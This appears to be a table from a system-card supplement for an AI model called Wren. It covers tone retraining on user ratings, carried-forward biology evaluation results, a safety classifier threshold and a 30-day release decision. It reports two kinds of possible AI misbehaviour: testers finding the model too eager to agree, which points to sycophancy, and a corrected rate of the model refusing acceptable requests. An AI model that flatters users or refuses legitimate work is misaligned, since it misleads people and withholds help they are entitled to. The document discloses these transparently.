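| Changes | Further training for a warmer tone, with a new reward signal from user ratings. Tools, system prompt and classifier (version 4) unchanged |
| Still applies | Wren 1.0 system card, edition 3: threat models (section 3, expires 1 October 2027) and classifier design (section 5). Safety Framework 2.1: thresholds |
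| Carried forward | Biology results from Wren 1.0, until this supplement expires. Wren 1.0 scored 12% against a threshold of 50%, and Wren 1.2 scored within one point of it on a shorter biology test |
| Known limitations | The company has no test for sycophancy, which the new reward signal could increase. Two of nine expert testers found the model too eager to agree |
| Correction | Supplement 1 said that Wren 1.1 refused 2.1% of acceptable requests. The correct figure is 3.1%. The company corrected Supplement 1 on the same day |
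| Risk finding | Misuse risk is higher than for Wren 1.0 but still acceptable under Safety Framework 2.1. This finding relies on the results above and the biology results. It lapses if the classifier misses more than 10 unsafe responses per 1,000 prompts |
| Decision | The safety director approved a 30-day release on 5 March 2027. The company will restore Wren 1.0 on 7 April unless a new version scores at least 96% on the safe-response test |
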